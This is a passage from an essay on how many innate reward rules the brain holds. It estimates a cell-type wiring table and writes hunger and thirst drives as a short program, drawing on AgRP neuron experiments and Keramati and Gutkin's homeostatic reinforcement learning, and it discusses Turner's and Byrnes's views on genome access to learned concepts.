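Chen and Macosko turn the uneven spread into a scaling law. They compare regions of the mouse brain by how many neurons and how many types each contains, and suppose that

T = aNᵇ

where N is the number of neurons in a region, T is the number of types, and a and b are constants. Taking logarithms gives log T = log a + b log N, so b is the slope of the line when both axes are logarithmic. They argue that b is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. They don't state values for b, but invented ones show the size of the claim. If b is 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons has 1.6 times as many types. If b is 1.2, it has 16 times as many.

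Their explanation is that the two subsystems grow for different reasons. A bigger cortex can store and process more, much as a language model improves when engineers add parameters without changing the code. Evolution can therefore enlarge the cortex by repeating the same module. The human cortex roughly doubled relative to the chimpanzee's in six million years, which Chen and Macosko attribute to extra divisions of the cells that produce cortical neurons. But a second copy of the swallowing circuit would be little more than a spare. To handle a new contingency, the steering subsystem needs a new circuit with its own cell types.

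The contrast between the regions looks solid, but the exponent b mostly measures how far neighbouring regions share their types. Suppose ten hypothalamic nuclei (compact groups of neurons) are the same size and each has 30 types found nowhere else. Going from one nucleus to all ten multiplies both neurons and types by ten, so b is exactly 1, however simple or complicated the nuclei are. Ten areas of cortex that share the same 100 types give b = 0. Only a value above 1 would show that larger regions are also more intricate for their size. That trend could not continue for long, because the number of neurons per type, N/T, would shrink as N grew, and a type cannot have fewer than one neuron.

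The points on the plot are also regions of a single species' brain, so they can't show how the number of types changes when evolution enlarges a hypothalamus. To see that, we would want hypothalamic cell types counted in many species, with the same method and at the same level of detail.

### Why innate wiring needs labels

These counts bear on reward only if the number of cell types is related to the number of rules. When Patel asked why the two should be linked, Marblestone pointed to the molecules by which neurons recognise each other.

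Every neuron contains the whole genome, so the genome can't address an instruction to one particular cell. It can only hold conditional instructions, such as "make surface protein C in a cell where proteins A and B are active". Two neurons in the same molecular state therefore put the same proteins on their surfaces, and a nerve fibre growing towards them has no chemical means of choosing one over the other. Suppose a detector for skittering things has to connect to the neurons that trigger the flinch and avoid the neurons next to them, which respond to salt. The two groups must then carry different proteins, which means they must use different genes, and an atlas with enough detail should put them in different clusters.

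If the cortex learns its contents, as Byrnes and Marblestone believe, it doesn't need this precision. Marblestone compares the cortex to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The code for a transformer with eight layers is hardly longer than the code for one with three.

Patrick Mineault, a computational neuroscientist, took up Patel's question in an essay whose opening appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Cell types*. He had long thought of cell types as a "mere 'implementation detail'", but changed his mind after talking with Marblestone, Byrnes, Zador and others. He starts from a point made by Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, that all primary rewards come from inside the animal. A steak is rewarding because innate circuits in the brain give a positive value to fat, salt, umami, heat and texture. On this view, every innate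 drive needs at least one genetically built path from a detector to a value. Because Mineault changed his mind after those conversations, his agreement adds little independent evidence.

The genome can label thousands of cell types without thousands of extra genes. If each gene in a set of 13 is either on or off, the set can mark 2¹³ = 8,192 kinds of cell, more than the mouse atlas contains. Yao and colleagues found that neurons do use such combinations. The genes that best distinguish types across the brain encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off, and a single one of these genes can be active in many types. *Foxp2*, for example, is strongly active in 1,340 clusters. The genome must also encode which labels connect to which, and this probably takes most of the information.

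Molecular labels are one of several ways to wire a circuit without learning. Fibres from the retina find their places in the superior colliculus partly by following smooth gradients of surface proteins, so neurons of the same type can connect differently depending on their position. The timing of growth can also determine which fibres meet. Many of the proteins that guide fibres are active mainly during development, so the adult atlases discussed here could merge neurons that had different labels when their wiring formed.

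Some direct evidence links gene activity to wiring. Medical Xpress' *Genes give neurons a 'GPS' to form the brain's neural circuits* (2026) describes a machine-learning analysis of mouse data in which, according to the researchers, genes encode a map that guides neurons to the right brain regions. The argument about reward rules needs more precision than this, because it depends on neurons choosing between neighbouring cell types within a nucleus.

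### From many types to a long reward function

One can plausibly infer innate wiring from innate rules, and cell types from innate wiring. Chen and Macosko argue in reverse, from thousands of cell types to a "high-dimensional" reward function, and each inference is weaker that way.

The number of types depends on how finely researchers divide the cells. Tadross and colleagues sorted the same 433,369 nuclei into 4, 13, 52, 156 or 452 groups, depending on the level of their hierarchy. In the mouse atlas, the count ranges from 34 classes to 5,322 clusters. Mukamel and Ngai, in *Perspectives on defining cell types in the brain*, argue that neuroscience lacks a complete list of types partly because types are hard to define. They would define a type by whatever gives a cell its identity, such as networks of genes and the DNA that regulates them.

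Yao and colleagues tested their groups by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the cells, training software on the rest, and checking how often it assigned the set-aside cells to their original groups. The median accuracy was 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters. The 338 subclasses therefore look reliable, while some of the 5,322 clusters blend into one another. A high score wouldn't show that the divisions exist in nature, because if someone divided a smooth gradient into five bands, software would also put most cells back in the right band.

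The count also depends on how many cells the researchers sampled. For example, one group of neurons that drives eating splits into five subclusters in the mouse data of Tadross and colleagues but does not split in the human data. They had 5,244 of these cells from mice and only 373 from people, however, and they warn against concluding that the mouse is more complex. This problem is worst in the steering subsystem, where Chen and Macosko say the vast majority of types are exceedingly rare. If 5% of cells are sampled, a type with 1,000 neurons in the whole brain yields about 50 cells, and fewer than 30 after typical losses to quality control. Yao and colleagues noticed that their method had missed some types in the midbrain and hindbrain, and added 33 clusters from a separate set of cell nuclei. More sampling could well raise the count.

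Some clusters may differ mainly in where their neurons came from, not in what those neurons do. Yao and colleagues found that a cell's gene activity closely matches its location, and that transcription factors, which also direct development in the embryo, best distinguish their cell types. Two neurons from neighbouring patches of embryonic tissue could keep different molecular markers for life and still perform the same computation. Other clusters consist mostly of cells from one sex, and a reward specification might cover those with one program and a different setting for each sex.

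The hypothalamus and brainstem also do much that has nothing to do with reward. The hindbrain controls breathing and heart rate, neurons in the brainstem hold the body upright, and the paraventricular nucleus regulates hormones. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* points out that the steering subsystem also has to supply reflexes that work from birth, before the animal has had time to learn. Chen and Macosko mention hundreds of stereotyped behaviours like swallowing, whose muscle sequences fail the deletion test. Nobody has sorted the clusters by whether they affect reward. If one in ten does, 300 of 3,000 types are relevant, and if half do, 1,500 are.

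Cell types do not match drives one to one either. TheScienceBreaker's *How does the brain orchestrate survival* reports that the paraventricular nucleus represents survival behaviours by combinations of cell types. Ten types, each either active or silent, could in principle produce 1,023 combinations with at least one type active, so the number of types could understate the number of distinct signals. One signal can also involve many types. Chen and Macosko note that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem carry the receptor for GLP-1, the hormone that several new obesity drugs imitate, and that these populations affect aversion to addictive drugs, relapse, and the immediate pleasure of taking them.

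The Transmitter's *From genes to dynamics* reports that many neurons encode several variables and change their role with the context, including in the hippocampus, where researchers once assigned each cell type a single job. The hippocampus belongs to the learning subsystem, so its neurons may be more flexible than those of the hypothalamus, but researchers should still check before assuming that a hypothalamic cell type has only one job.

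Even after these deductions, the atlases are evidence against the view that the steering subsystem holds only a few dozen simple rules. If it did, it would be hard to see why it needs a greater variety of cell types than the cortex, which has many more neurons. This variety is decent evidence that the innate machinery as a whole is large, but much weaker evidence about reward, because the share that affects reward could be small.

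### A wiring table in kilobytes

The molecular-label argument does suggest a way to put a size on the innate circuits. If neurons connect by type, one can describe the wiring by listing, for each type, the types it connects to and how strongly. With T types, P partners for each, and s bits for the strength of a connection, the list takes

T × P × (log₂T + s) bits

because naming one partner out of T takes log₂T bits.

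The steering subsystem might contain 3,000 of the mouse's 5,205 clusters of neurons, though that share is a guess. If each of these 3,000 types has 10 partners, a table of their connections has 30,000 entries. Each entry takes 19.6 bits, with 11.6 to name the partner and 8 to record the connection's strength as one of 256 levels. The whole table is about 73 kilobytes, the size of roughly 1,500 lines of code at 50 bytes a line.

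The size of the table depends less on the number of types and the connection strengths than on how many partners each type has, which nobody knows. Marblestone told Patel that researchers don't know how the types are connected. With 100 partners per type, the table would be ten times as large.

| Assumed types | Partners per type | Size of table | Equivalent lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 6 kilobytes | 120 |
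| 3,000 | 10 | 73 kilobytes | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 733 kilobytes | 14,700 |
| 3,000 | all 3,000 | 9 megabytes | 180,000 |

(The last row needs no names because every type has an entry for every other, so each entry uses only the 8 bits for strength.) All of these would fit within the constrained part of the genome, so its size doesn't help us choose between them. Halving the precision of the strengths to 4 bits would shorten the 73-kilobyte table by only a fifth. The order of a type's partners carries no information, so an encoding that left it out could save about another 8 kilobytes.

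Ten partners was an arbitrary choice, so it means very little that 1,500 lines is close to Patel's thousand and not far from the few thousand that Byrnes guessed for the human hypothalamus in a *Book review*. A hundred partners would have been just as reasonable and would have given a total close to neither.

The table also leaves out how each type combines its inputs, how quickly it responds, and how its sensitivity changes after a meal or at puberty. Twenty numbers per type for such properties, at 8 bits each, would add 60 kilobytes and nearly double the 73-kilobyte version. The table also omits signaling without synapses, in which neurons release neuropeptides, small proteins that can reach cells some distance away. Chen and Macosko count dozens of these systems, many of which start in steering-subsystem cells and have receptors throughout the brain. Neurons of one type in the superior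 colliculus respond to different parts of the visual field, so a detector for looming birds needs a map of space that a single row can't hold. On the other hand, the table includes the wiring for breathing and posture, which the reward specification doesn't need.

More importantly, a 1,500-line table can't be read and understood like a 1,500-line program. A typical entry would be "type 1,204 connects to type 87 with strength 143". Legibility requires being able to predict, for example, what reward follows when a hungry mouse smells a fox, and someone could memorise all 30,000 entries and still be unable to do that. The 1,973 parameters behind the digit detector have the same problem.

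A circuit of only two types shows how much can hide in a single entry. Let X and Y be two groups of neurons that drive competing responses and inhibit each other with strength w. X receives an input of 1 and Y an input of 0.9. If activity can't fall below zero, the circuit settles where

x = max(0, 1 − wy) and y = max(0, 0.9 − wx)

With w = 0.5, both groups stay active, at about 0.73 and 0.53, and the animal's state is a blend of the two drives. With w = 1.5, the blend is unstable and one group silences the other. The group that was ahead at the start usually wins. The tables for the two circuits are the same length and differ in one number, but a person would describe the first circuit as "add up the two drives, giving a little more weight to X" and the second as "stay with whatever you were doing".

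The circuit behaves in a third way between those two values. X always wins when w is between 0.9 and about 1.111, because Y at its full activity of 0.9 can hold X at zero only if 0.9w is at least 1. If the 256 levels of strength cover the range from 0 to 2, they are about 0.008 apart, so strengths of 1.110 and 1.112 would round to the same entry. Near that threshold, even a table that lists every partner correctly might not show whether Y can keep a lead.

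## Writing hunger and thirst as code

A table of connections is hard to read, so it helps to write a few drives as a program. Hunger and thirst are the best candidates because neuroscientists can measure what the body lacks, record the neurons involved, and switch them on and off. The program below starts from the most compact proposal and grows as experimental findings are added. Letters in the code stand for numbers that someone would have to measure.

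### Reward as a fall in distance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat the state of the body as a point in a space with one axis for each quantity the body regulates, such as water, glucose or temperature. The ideal state, or set point, is another point in that space. If hᵢ is the present level of quantity i and hᵢ* is its ideal level, the drive is

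D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

and the reward for an outcome that moves the body from H to H + K is the fall in the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, whose drive-reduction theory dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s.

When n and m are both 2, D is the straight-line distance. Suppose an animal is 30 units short of water and 40 short of energy. Its drive is √(30² + 40²) = 50. A meal that halves the energy deficit lowers the drive to √(30² + 20²) ≈ 36.1, so the reward is about 13.9. If the animal had not been thirsty, the reward for the same meal would have been 40 − 20 = 20.

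Straight-line distance therefore makes food less rewarding to a thirsty animal, which agrees with experiments in which one need suppresses appetite for something else, as when calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus. But for a hungry animal with no other need, a meal of 20 units has a reward of 20 whether the animal is 40 units short or only 20, although rats work harder for food the longer they have gone without it. To match this behaviour too, Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1.

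| Outcome for an animal short of energy | n = 2, m = 2 | n = 3, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units, energy deficit of 40 | 20 | 163.5 |
| 20 units, energy deficit of 20 | 20 | 89.4 |
| 20 units, energy deficit of 40, water deficit of 30 | 13.9 | 114.6 |
| Even chance of 40 units or nothing, energy deficit of 40 | 20 | 126.5 |

The two columns are in different units, so only comparisons within a column mean anything. With n = 3 and m = 2, bigger meals earn more, hunger raises the value of food, thirst lowers it, and a certain meal is better than a gamble with the same average. All four agree with animal behaviour. (Keramati and Gutkin print the inequality for competing needs with its sign reversed, but the formula does what their text describes. They also call the case n = m = 1 ordinary distance, which is true only for a single need. With several needs it adds up the deficits, and thirst then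 has no effect on the value of food.)

They also prove that an animal collecting this reward will look after its body. Let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be the drive at successive steps, and let γ be the discount on future reward. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Because D₀ is fixed, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the discounted total of deviations lowest. With γ = 0.9 and D₀ = 50, an animal whose drive goes from 50 to 20 to 0 earns 30 + 0.9 × 20 = 48, while one whose drive goes from 50 to 40 to 0 earns 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46. Without discounting, the delay would not matter and both would earn 50.

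The proof also implies that behaviour alone may not reveal the brain's program, because a rule that punished the animal at each step for the current size of its drive would favour the same behaviour as a rule that rewarded each reduction in drive.

As code, the proposal takes six lines:

```
def drive(body):
    total = sum(abs(target[i] - body[i])**n for i in needs)
    return total**(1/m)

def reward(body, outcome):
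    after = {i: body[i] + outcome[i] for i in needs}
    return drive(body) - drive(after)
```

The program can be this short partly because the agent learns much of its behavior. Keramati and Gutkin modeled an experiment in which rats received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with this reward function learned the same anticipatory response without a rule written for it.

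### Estimating a meal from its taste

The six lines assume that the brain knows what a meal will do to the body, but digestion takes far longer than a bite. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates the effect from the taste and feel of food and water. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals pecked a key for water. Those given water by mouth learned to peck a new key, while those given the same amount through a tube into the stomach did not. Water through the tube ended thirst just as well, though. When experimenters split the water between mouth and tube in various proportions, the animals stopped after the same total.

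A two-line function, `estimate(mouth)`, estimates energy from sweetness and fat, and water from wetness. `reward` uses this estimate in place of `outcome`, and the program is now eight lines long. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because it tastes sweet but has no calories, so the function overestimates its energy. Whether evolution or experience sets the estimate is an open question, and Keramati and Gutkin allow for both.

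They also add a bonus T to the reward for very palatable food, because animals keep eating it after they have met their needs. The bonus fits on the existing last line of the code. In their simulation, an agent that started 50 units below its set point returned to the set point on ordinary food but settled above it on palatable food with the same calories.

This bonus can be written in more than one way. If the drive is the square of the deficit, adding T to the reward is mathematically the same as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the energy in each portion, or underestimating the body's present energy by T/(2K). The three programs could be read as a preference for the food, a higher energy target, and an overestimate of hunger. A record of what the animal ate could not distinguish them, but recordings from the brain might.

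### Neurons that go quiet at the sight of food

The most useful recordings come from AgRP neurons, a small group in the hypothalamus named after a protein they release. Fasting makes these neurons more active, and switching them on makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. Until 2015, researchers generally thought these neurons responded to hormones and nutrients in the blood, and became less active gradually as a meal took effect.

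Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, gave the AgRP neurons of mice a protein that glows when the cells are active, and recorded the glow through an optical fibre. When they gave chow to mice that had fasted overnight, the signal fell by 37% within five minutes. On average, 96% of that drop came before the first bite. A rubber stopper the size of a piece of chow had almost no effect.

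The response depended on the food and on whether the mouse had fasted. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54% in fasted mice and by 24% in fed mice, whereas chow had no measurable effect in fed mice. Peanut butter in a container that the mice could see and smell through, but not open, also lowered the signal. Peanut butter hidden under the cage had a smaller effect, 12% after a minute, which wore off within eight minutes. When Chen and colleagues took chow away after two minutes, the activity recovered more slowly than it had fallen. The time constant (the time a change takes to be roughly two-thirds complete) was 15 seconds for the fall and 258 seconds for the recovery.

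A fibre measures the average activity of many cells, so it could have missed a group that behaved differently. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (Betley, Xu and colleagues, 2015) imaged single AgRP neurons in four hungry mice. When the mice got chow, 106 of 110 neurons became less active and one became more active. A block of wood reduced the neurons' activity only until the mouse touched it. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* recorded electrical spikes and also found that AgRP neurons fired less during feeding.

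These findings require a bigger change to the program. The hunger signal is no longer the energy deficit, because it falls before the deficit does. The program has to compute the signal separately, and reward then depends on changes in the signal:

```
def drive(signal):
    return sum(signal[i]**n for i in needs)**(1/m)

def reward(before, now, mouth):
    return drive(before) - drive(now) + d*mouth.sweet + e*mouth.fat

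def hunger(old, body, food):
    need = max(0, target["energy"] - body["energy"])
    relief = min(need, food.energy) + food.treat
    aim = max(0, base + need - relief)
    speed = 1/15 if aim < old else 1/258
    return old + speed*(aim - old)
```

The `relief` line comes from the chow and peanut butter results. Chow provides energy, which counts only up to the size of the need, so it does nothing for a fed mouse. Peanut butter is also a treat, which counts regardless of need. The two effects roughly add up, since 37% and 24% make 61% and Chen and colleagues measured 54 ± 6% for the two together. This is a loose check because the percentages start from different baselines. The `speed` line uses the two time constants, and the program runs once a second.

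`food` is the brain's forecast of the food on offer, and the brain learns much of that forecast. Betley and colleagues repeatedly gave mice a brief light and sound before liquid food. After training, the cue alone quietened the AgRP neurons, and eating had little further effect. A short-term predictor could learn such a forecast. The innate program would then need to provide only the predictor's target, which is the taste estimate, so `estimate` stays in the program. Including a simple two-line version of thirst, the program is now 14 lines long.

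One result is awkward for this division of the work. Chen and colleagues' mice had never encountered chocolate, yet their AgRP neurons responded the first time they got it. The response became faster with repetition, and its time constant fell from 40 seconds to 17. The mice may have generalised from chow, or they may have an innate detector for some food smells, which would need its own code.

### Signals from the gut

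If an animal doesn't eat the food, the hunger signal returns. If it does eat, nutrients in the gut help keep the signal low, partly through hormones such as cholecystokinin and peptide YY. Fat tissue releases leptin, which acts over hours. In *Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal brainstem*, Ly, Yi and colleagues delivered food directly into the stomachs of mice and found that most neurons in one brainstem nucleus became steadily more active over several minutes. Researchers have long thought that this kind of feedback ends a meal.

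*A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* (2025) adds evidence that the early and late parts of the AgRP response have different causes. It describes neurons in the paraventricular nucleus that excite AgRP neurons. When a fasted mouse gets a chow pellet, the activity of these paraventricular neurons drops with a time constant of about 7.5 seconds, then gradually recovers. The AgRP neurons stay quiet for tens of minutes, so something else must keep them quiet later on.

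A gut term goes into the program's existing `need` line. Fullness needs a separate signal because the revised `reward` no longer penalizes an animal for going past its set point. Two more lines return the amount by which the stomach exceeds a comfortable load, bringing the program to 16 lines.

Taste encourages an animal to keep eating, but in a different part of the brain it also quietens the hunger neurons. *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food* points out that behaviour alone cannot separate these effects, since an observer sees only their combined result. The program already includes both, the first in `reward` and the second through the forecast in `hunger`.

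### Whether hunger punishes or makes food better

The program assumes that a fall in the hunger signal is rewarding. Betley and colleagues tested this. They gave well-fed mice two flavoured gels with no nutritional value, and switched on the AgRP neurons with light while the mice ate one of them. The mice came to like that flavour less. Hungry mice came to prefer a flavour that they had tasted while a drug silenced their AgRP neurons. Hungry mice also spent more time in the part of a chamber where they had received the drug without food present, but fed mice did not. These results fit a signal that is unpleasant while it lasts and brings relief when it stops.

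Another experiment tested the same idea with food. Eleven well-fed mice pressed a lever for pellets while light kept their AgRP neurons active, and the light stayed on after the food was gone. At first they pressed as often as hungry mice. Over 15 sessions their pressing fell almost to the level of mice without stimulation, while hungry mice kept pressing. The natural explanation is that food stopped being worth the effort once it no longer relieved the hunger. The stimulated mice still ate as much freely available food as before.

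The 2015 recordings showed that AgRP neurons go quiet before the first bite, which raises the question of how they make an animal eat. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), experimenters stimulated the neurons before food was available, then stopped and offered food. The mice came to prefer foods and flavours that followed the stimulation, and a single trial was enough to make them overeat the paired food later. The effect of hunger evidently outlasts the neurons' activity. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (Chen, Essner and colleagues, 2019) traces this lasting effect to NPY, a neuropeptide that AgRP neurons release.

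The review *Obesity* calls the disagreement unresolved and suggests that it may depend on whether food is available. The program can include both mechanisms. Two lines keep a fading record of recent hunger, called `craving`, and the taste terms in `reward` grow with it. This also allows for the finding in *Hypothalamic neuronal circuits regulating hunger-induced taste modification* that hunger increases the preference for sweet tastes in species from fruit flies to humans. The total is 18 lines.

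But the extra lines make the program's predictions less definite. Without `craving`, it predicts that mice under constant stimulation will gradually give up on the lever, which they did. With `craving`, constant stimulation also makes the food taste better, so the mice might keep pressing. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured that.

### Thirst

Thirst begins with neurons in the subfornical organ and a neighbouring structure. These areas lack a blood-brain barrier, so their neurons can sense how concentrated the blood is. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports that stimulating one group of these neurons makes mice drink at once. Betley and colleagues found that mice also avoid the side of a chamber where they receive this stimulation, so thirst seems to punish much as hunger does. However, in the 2016 experiments on hunger neurons, stimulating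 thirst neurons in advance had no lasting effect. `craving` therefore applies to food but not water, and the two drives cannot share all their code.

Keramati and Gutkin's formula would stop an animal drinking once its deficit was gone, but the brain appears to have a separate mechanism for stopping. According to the review *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms*, one population of neurons triggers thirst and another suppresses it, a result that Yuki Oka and colleagues published in 2015. In *Distinct CCK-positive SFO neurons are involved in persistent or transient suppression*, Matsuda, Hiyama and colleagues (2020) divide the suppressing neurons into those with a lasting effect and those with a brief one. Their laboratory had already found that thirst neurons are suppressed when the body is short of sodium, which makes sense because too much water dilutes the blood and can be dangerous.

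Christopher Zimmerman and colleagues reported in 2016 that thirst neurons also anticipate the effects of eating and drinking. According to the same review, these neurons respond to signals from the mouth during both and combine them with information about the blood. This would help explain why people drink with meals and why a drink quenches thirst so quickly. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) notes that several bites of food are enough to make an animal thirsty, and describes circuits that adjust vasopressin, which makes the kidneys save water, before the blood changes. With the body held fixed, the vasopressin circuits fail the deletion test, so they don't go into the program. The body clock does go in, because *Circadian Rhythms of the Hypothalamus* describes a connection from the clock to the thirst neurons that produces thirst in advance of need.

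The plain two-line version of thirst becomes five lines:

```
def thirst(body, mouth, clock):
    need = max(0, body.saltiness - normal)
    need += f*mouth.food + g*clock.anticipation
    if body.sodium < low: need = need*cut
    return max(0, need - h*mouth.recent_water)
```

The program is now 21 lines long, and the thirst function is starting to accumulate special cases, as Chen and Macosko would expect. The sodium exception and the clock term don't follow from the goal of keeping the body near its set point, although each makes sense in hindsight.

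### Whether the line count levels off

Other findings add lines to the hunger code in the same way. *Cold-induced hyperphagia requires AgRP neuron activation in mice* reports that cooling the floor of a cage from 30°C to 14°C within a minute made AgRP neurons more active. This effect takes one line. In *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat*, six weeks on a high-fat diet weakened the neurons' response to the presentation of food, and the response recovered after four weeks on chow. Another line updates the strength of this response. Sodium is a separate need, and an appetite for it takes two more lines.

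| Finding | Lines added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Reward as a fall in distance from the set point | 6 | 6 |
| Estimates from taste, and a bonus for palatable food | 2 | 8 |
| Hunger neurons that respond to the sight of food | 6 | 14 |
| Gut signals | 2 | 16 |
| Lasting effect of hunger on the value of food | 2 | 18 |
| Anticipation and suppression of thirst | 3 | 21 |
| Cold, diet and sodium | 4 | 25 |

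The count is still growing, but mostly through small additions. `drive` has not changed since the hunger recordings, and `reward` has changed only in its taste terms. Most of the later findings add a term, a condition or a short function, and some add nothing. *Adrenergic modulation of melanocortin pathway by hunger signals* (2023) describes brainstem neurons that strengthen the output of AgRP neurons and may in turn be excited by them. This loop adds cells and connections to the wiring diagram, but it might only increase a number in an existing line of the program. Cases like this could partly explain the gap between the number of cell types and the number of rules.

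The line count is provisional. A different programmer could write the same rules in 15 lines or 40. The program covers healthy mice in a laboratory and omits pregnancy, illness and appetites for particular nutrients other than sodium. It also contains about 25 numbers that have to be measured, roughly one per line, so these numbers make up as much of the specification as the logic does.

Hunger and thirst also need only simple detectors. `mouth.sweet` depends on taste receptors, and `body.saltiness` on neurons that sense the blood. Only `food` involves recognising an object, and the program leaves most of that to learning. Energy, water and sodium have averaged about eight lines each here, so a hundred innate drives of that length would take about 800 lines. But the hundred is a guess, and a drive that depends on recognising another animal would probably need more code.

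### Behaviour the program was not written to fit

With 25 adjustable numbers, a program can match many results without being right, so a better test is whether it matches new ones. Chen and colleagues offered fasted mice chow and peanut butter one after the other, in both orders. After peanut butter, chow had no effect on the AgRP neurons. After chow, peanut butter still had an effect, though smaller than usual. The `relief` line gives the same result, because either food covers the need for energy and only peanut butter adds a treat. In the program, hunger also rebounds less if the food is removed after 30 minutes instead of two, because the mouse has eaten more by then. Chen and colleagues found this too. These successes are modest, because they come from the same laboratory and the same neurons as the results that shaped the line.

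Salt is a more demanding test. According to *Parallels and Overlap*, animals that have never tasted a concentrated salt solution drink it eagerly as soon as they are short of sodium. A system that had to learn the value of salt from experience could not do this, but one that uses Keramati and Gutkin's formula can, if sodium is one of its needs and the link from salty taste to sodium is innate. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to dopamine responses to salt. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) combines it with a neural network to model how animals eat over long periods. Keramati and Gutkin say that the formula covers only rewards tied to a regulated bodily quantity, and that extending it to social rewards or novelty remains a challenge.

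They also proposed tests that could count against the formula. If a lever that delivered 1 gram of food suddenly delivers an eighth of a gram, they expect a short burst of pressing before the animal settles at a new rate. In older models, where an animal acts only when it drops below its set point, the rate switches straight from low to high. Under the formula, a large enough portion should also become punishing, because it overshoots the set point. In models where reward is the deficit multiplied by the size of the portion, a larger portion is always more rewarding.

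The program fails one test that experimenters have already run. Betley and colleagues tried to train well-fed mice to press a lever or poke their noses into a hole to turn off the stimulation of their AgRP neurons. They also tried to train hungry mice to silence these neurons in the same way. Neither group learned to do it, but a standard reinforcement learner running the 25 lines would have, because the fall in the hunger signal should have been rewarding in both cases.

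The fall may have been too slow or too weak, and Betley and colleagues note that AgRP activity is much less aversive than a shock. But mice did learn from the same signal which flavours and places to prefer. Betley and colleagues conclude that it supports learning about cues and doesn't readily extend to learning about actions. If that is right, `reward` would have to return at least two numbers instead of one, with one teaching an animal what to like and another teaching it what to do. The program would also have to specify how much each drive contributes to each number.

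## Writing drives that depend on learned concepts

The hunger program could leave the recognition of food to learning because food eventually reaches the tongue and gut, where innate detectors can check it. Many human drives have no such check. For example, people mind when others think they are stupid, but no receptor detects that. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, last revised in March 2025, Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics seems to imply that she thinks the listener is stupid. The listener's concepts of Rita, politics and the insult are learned patterns in the cortex. Like the concept of debt, they have no fixed neurons that the genome could connect to an innate reaction, yet they have to trigger one. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. Learning alone can't solve it, because a learning algorithm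 needs a signal that marks the right answers, and something innate has to supply that signal.

### Turner's argument that the genome cannot reach values

In his 2022 essay *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that the genome can't make people afraid of death by specifying a circuit that fires when, and only when, they are thinking about death. Suppose we want to train an AI that values trees. It will probably learn a concept of a tree, but before training nobody can say which circuits will hold the concept or how they will encode it. So nobody can write an algorithm in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. The same problem applies to the genome and the brain. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person, and the neurons for "death" presumably vary more.

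He applies this to many other thoughts, arguing that no hard-wired circuit detects that a person is thinking about family, power or cheating on a partner, that someone else has higher status, or that a story is fictional. If he is right, none of these can be in the reward specification. The genome can wire circuits to the senses, however, because sensory neurons lie in predictable places. For example, it could wire a detector for cute faces to the retina, and the detector could trigger reward.

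Evolution might still have exploited some regularity in where concepts form. Edge detectors form early in the visual pathway and shape detectors further along, so perhaps the concept of a person usually forms at a predictable distance from both. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the cortex, so a circuit wired to the usual location of "person" would connect to something else. Since blind people care about others, such a circuit can't be what makes people care. He put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to the researcher Richard Ngo, and lowered it to 3% in August 2022.

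The case of blindness is a good argument that learned concepts have no fixed location in the brain, but the genome could still pick out a concept by examples. Suppose crude innate detectors respond to some faces, voices and touches, and a learning circuit receives a broad sample of cortical activity. That circuit can find whichever patterns tend to be active when a detector fires, wherever they are. A blind child would still get examples from voices and touch. Turner's argument is compatible with this. He accepts that the genome indirectly specifies the whole adult brain and denies only that it directly specifies detectors for learned concepts, so much of the dispute is about what "directly" means.

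A reviewer of the essay objected that evolution had built control circuits long before the cortex, and had tied the newer areas to them through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. As an example, the reviewer noted that merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the old fear circuits. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the genome has meaningful access to abstract concepts. The request was fair, because the example shows that a thought can trigger an old circuit but not how the connection formed.

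Turner takes the genome's lack of access to learned concepts as strong evidence that the innate machinery is relatively simple, in the sense that the code for a machine-learning experiment is simple compared with the network it trains. But the same obstacle could make the reward specification longer. If status mattered to our ancestors' survival and the genome had no access to the concept, the specification had to rely on cues that were accessible to the genome, and there could be many. Byrnes suggests that height is one such cue. He thinks people have an innate jolt of arousal when they meet someone tall, because a tall person might win a fight.

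### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Byrnes's own answer uses the learning circuits he calls short-term predictors. He explains it most fully in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first posted in 2024, and his simplest example is a spider.

The first part is an innate detector, like the one Marblestone described for small skittering things, that triggers a flinch and a surge of arousal. Byrnes expects it to be crude, closer to a test for blobs and textures of motion than to a modern image classifier. It fires for centipedes and harmless spiders, and misses an odd-looking venomous spider that sits still.

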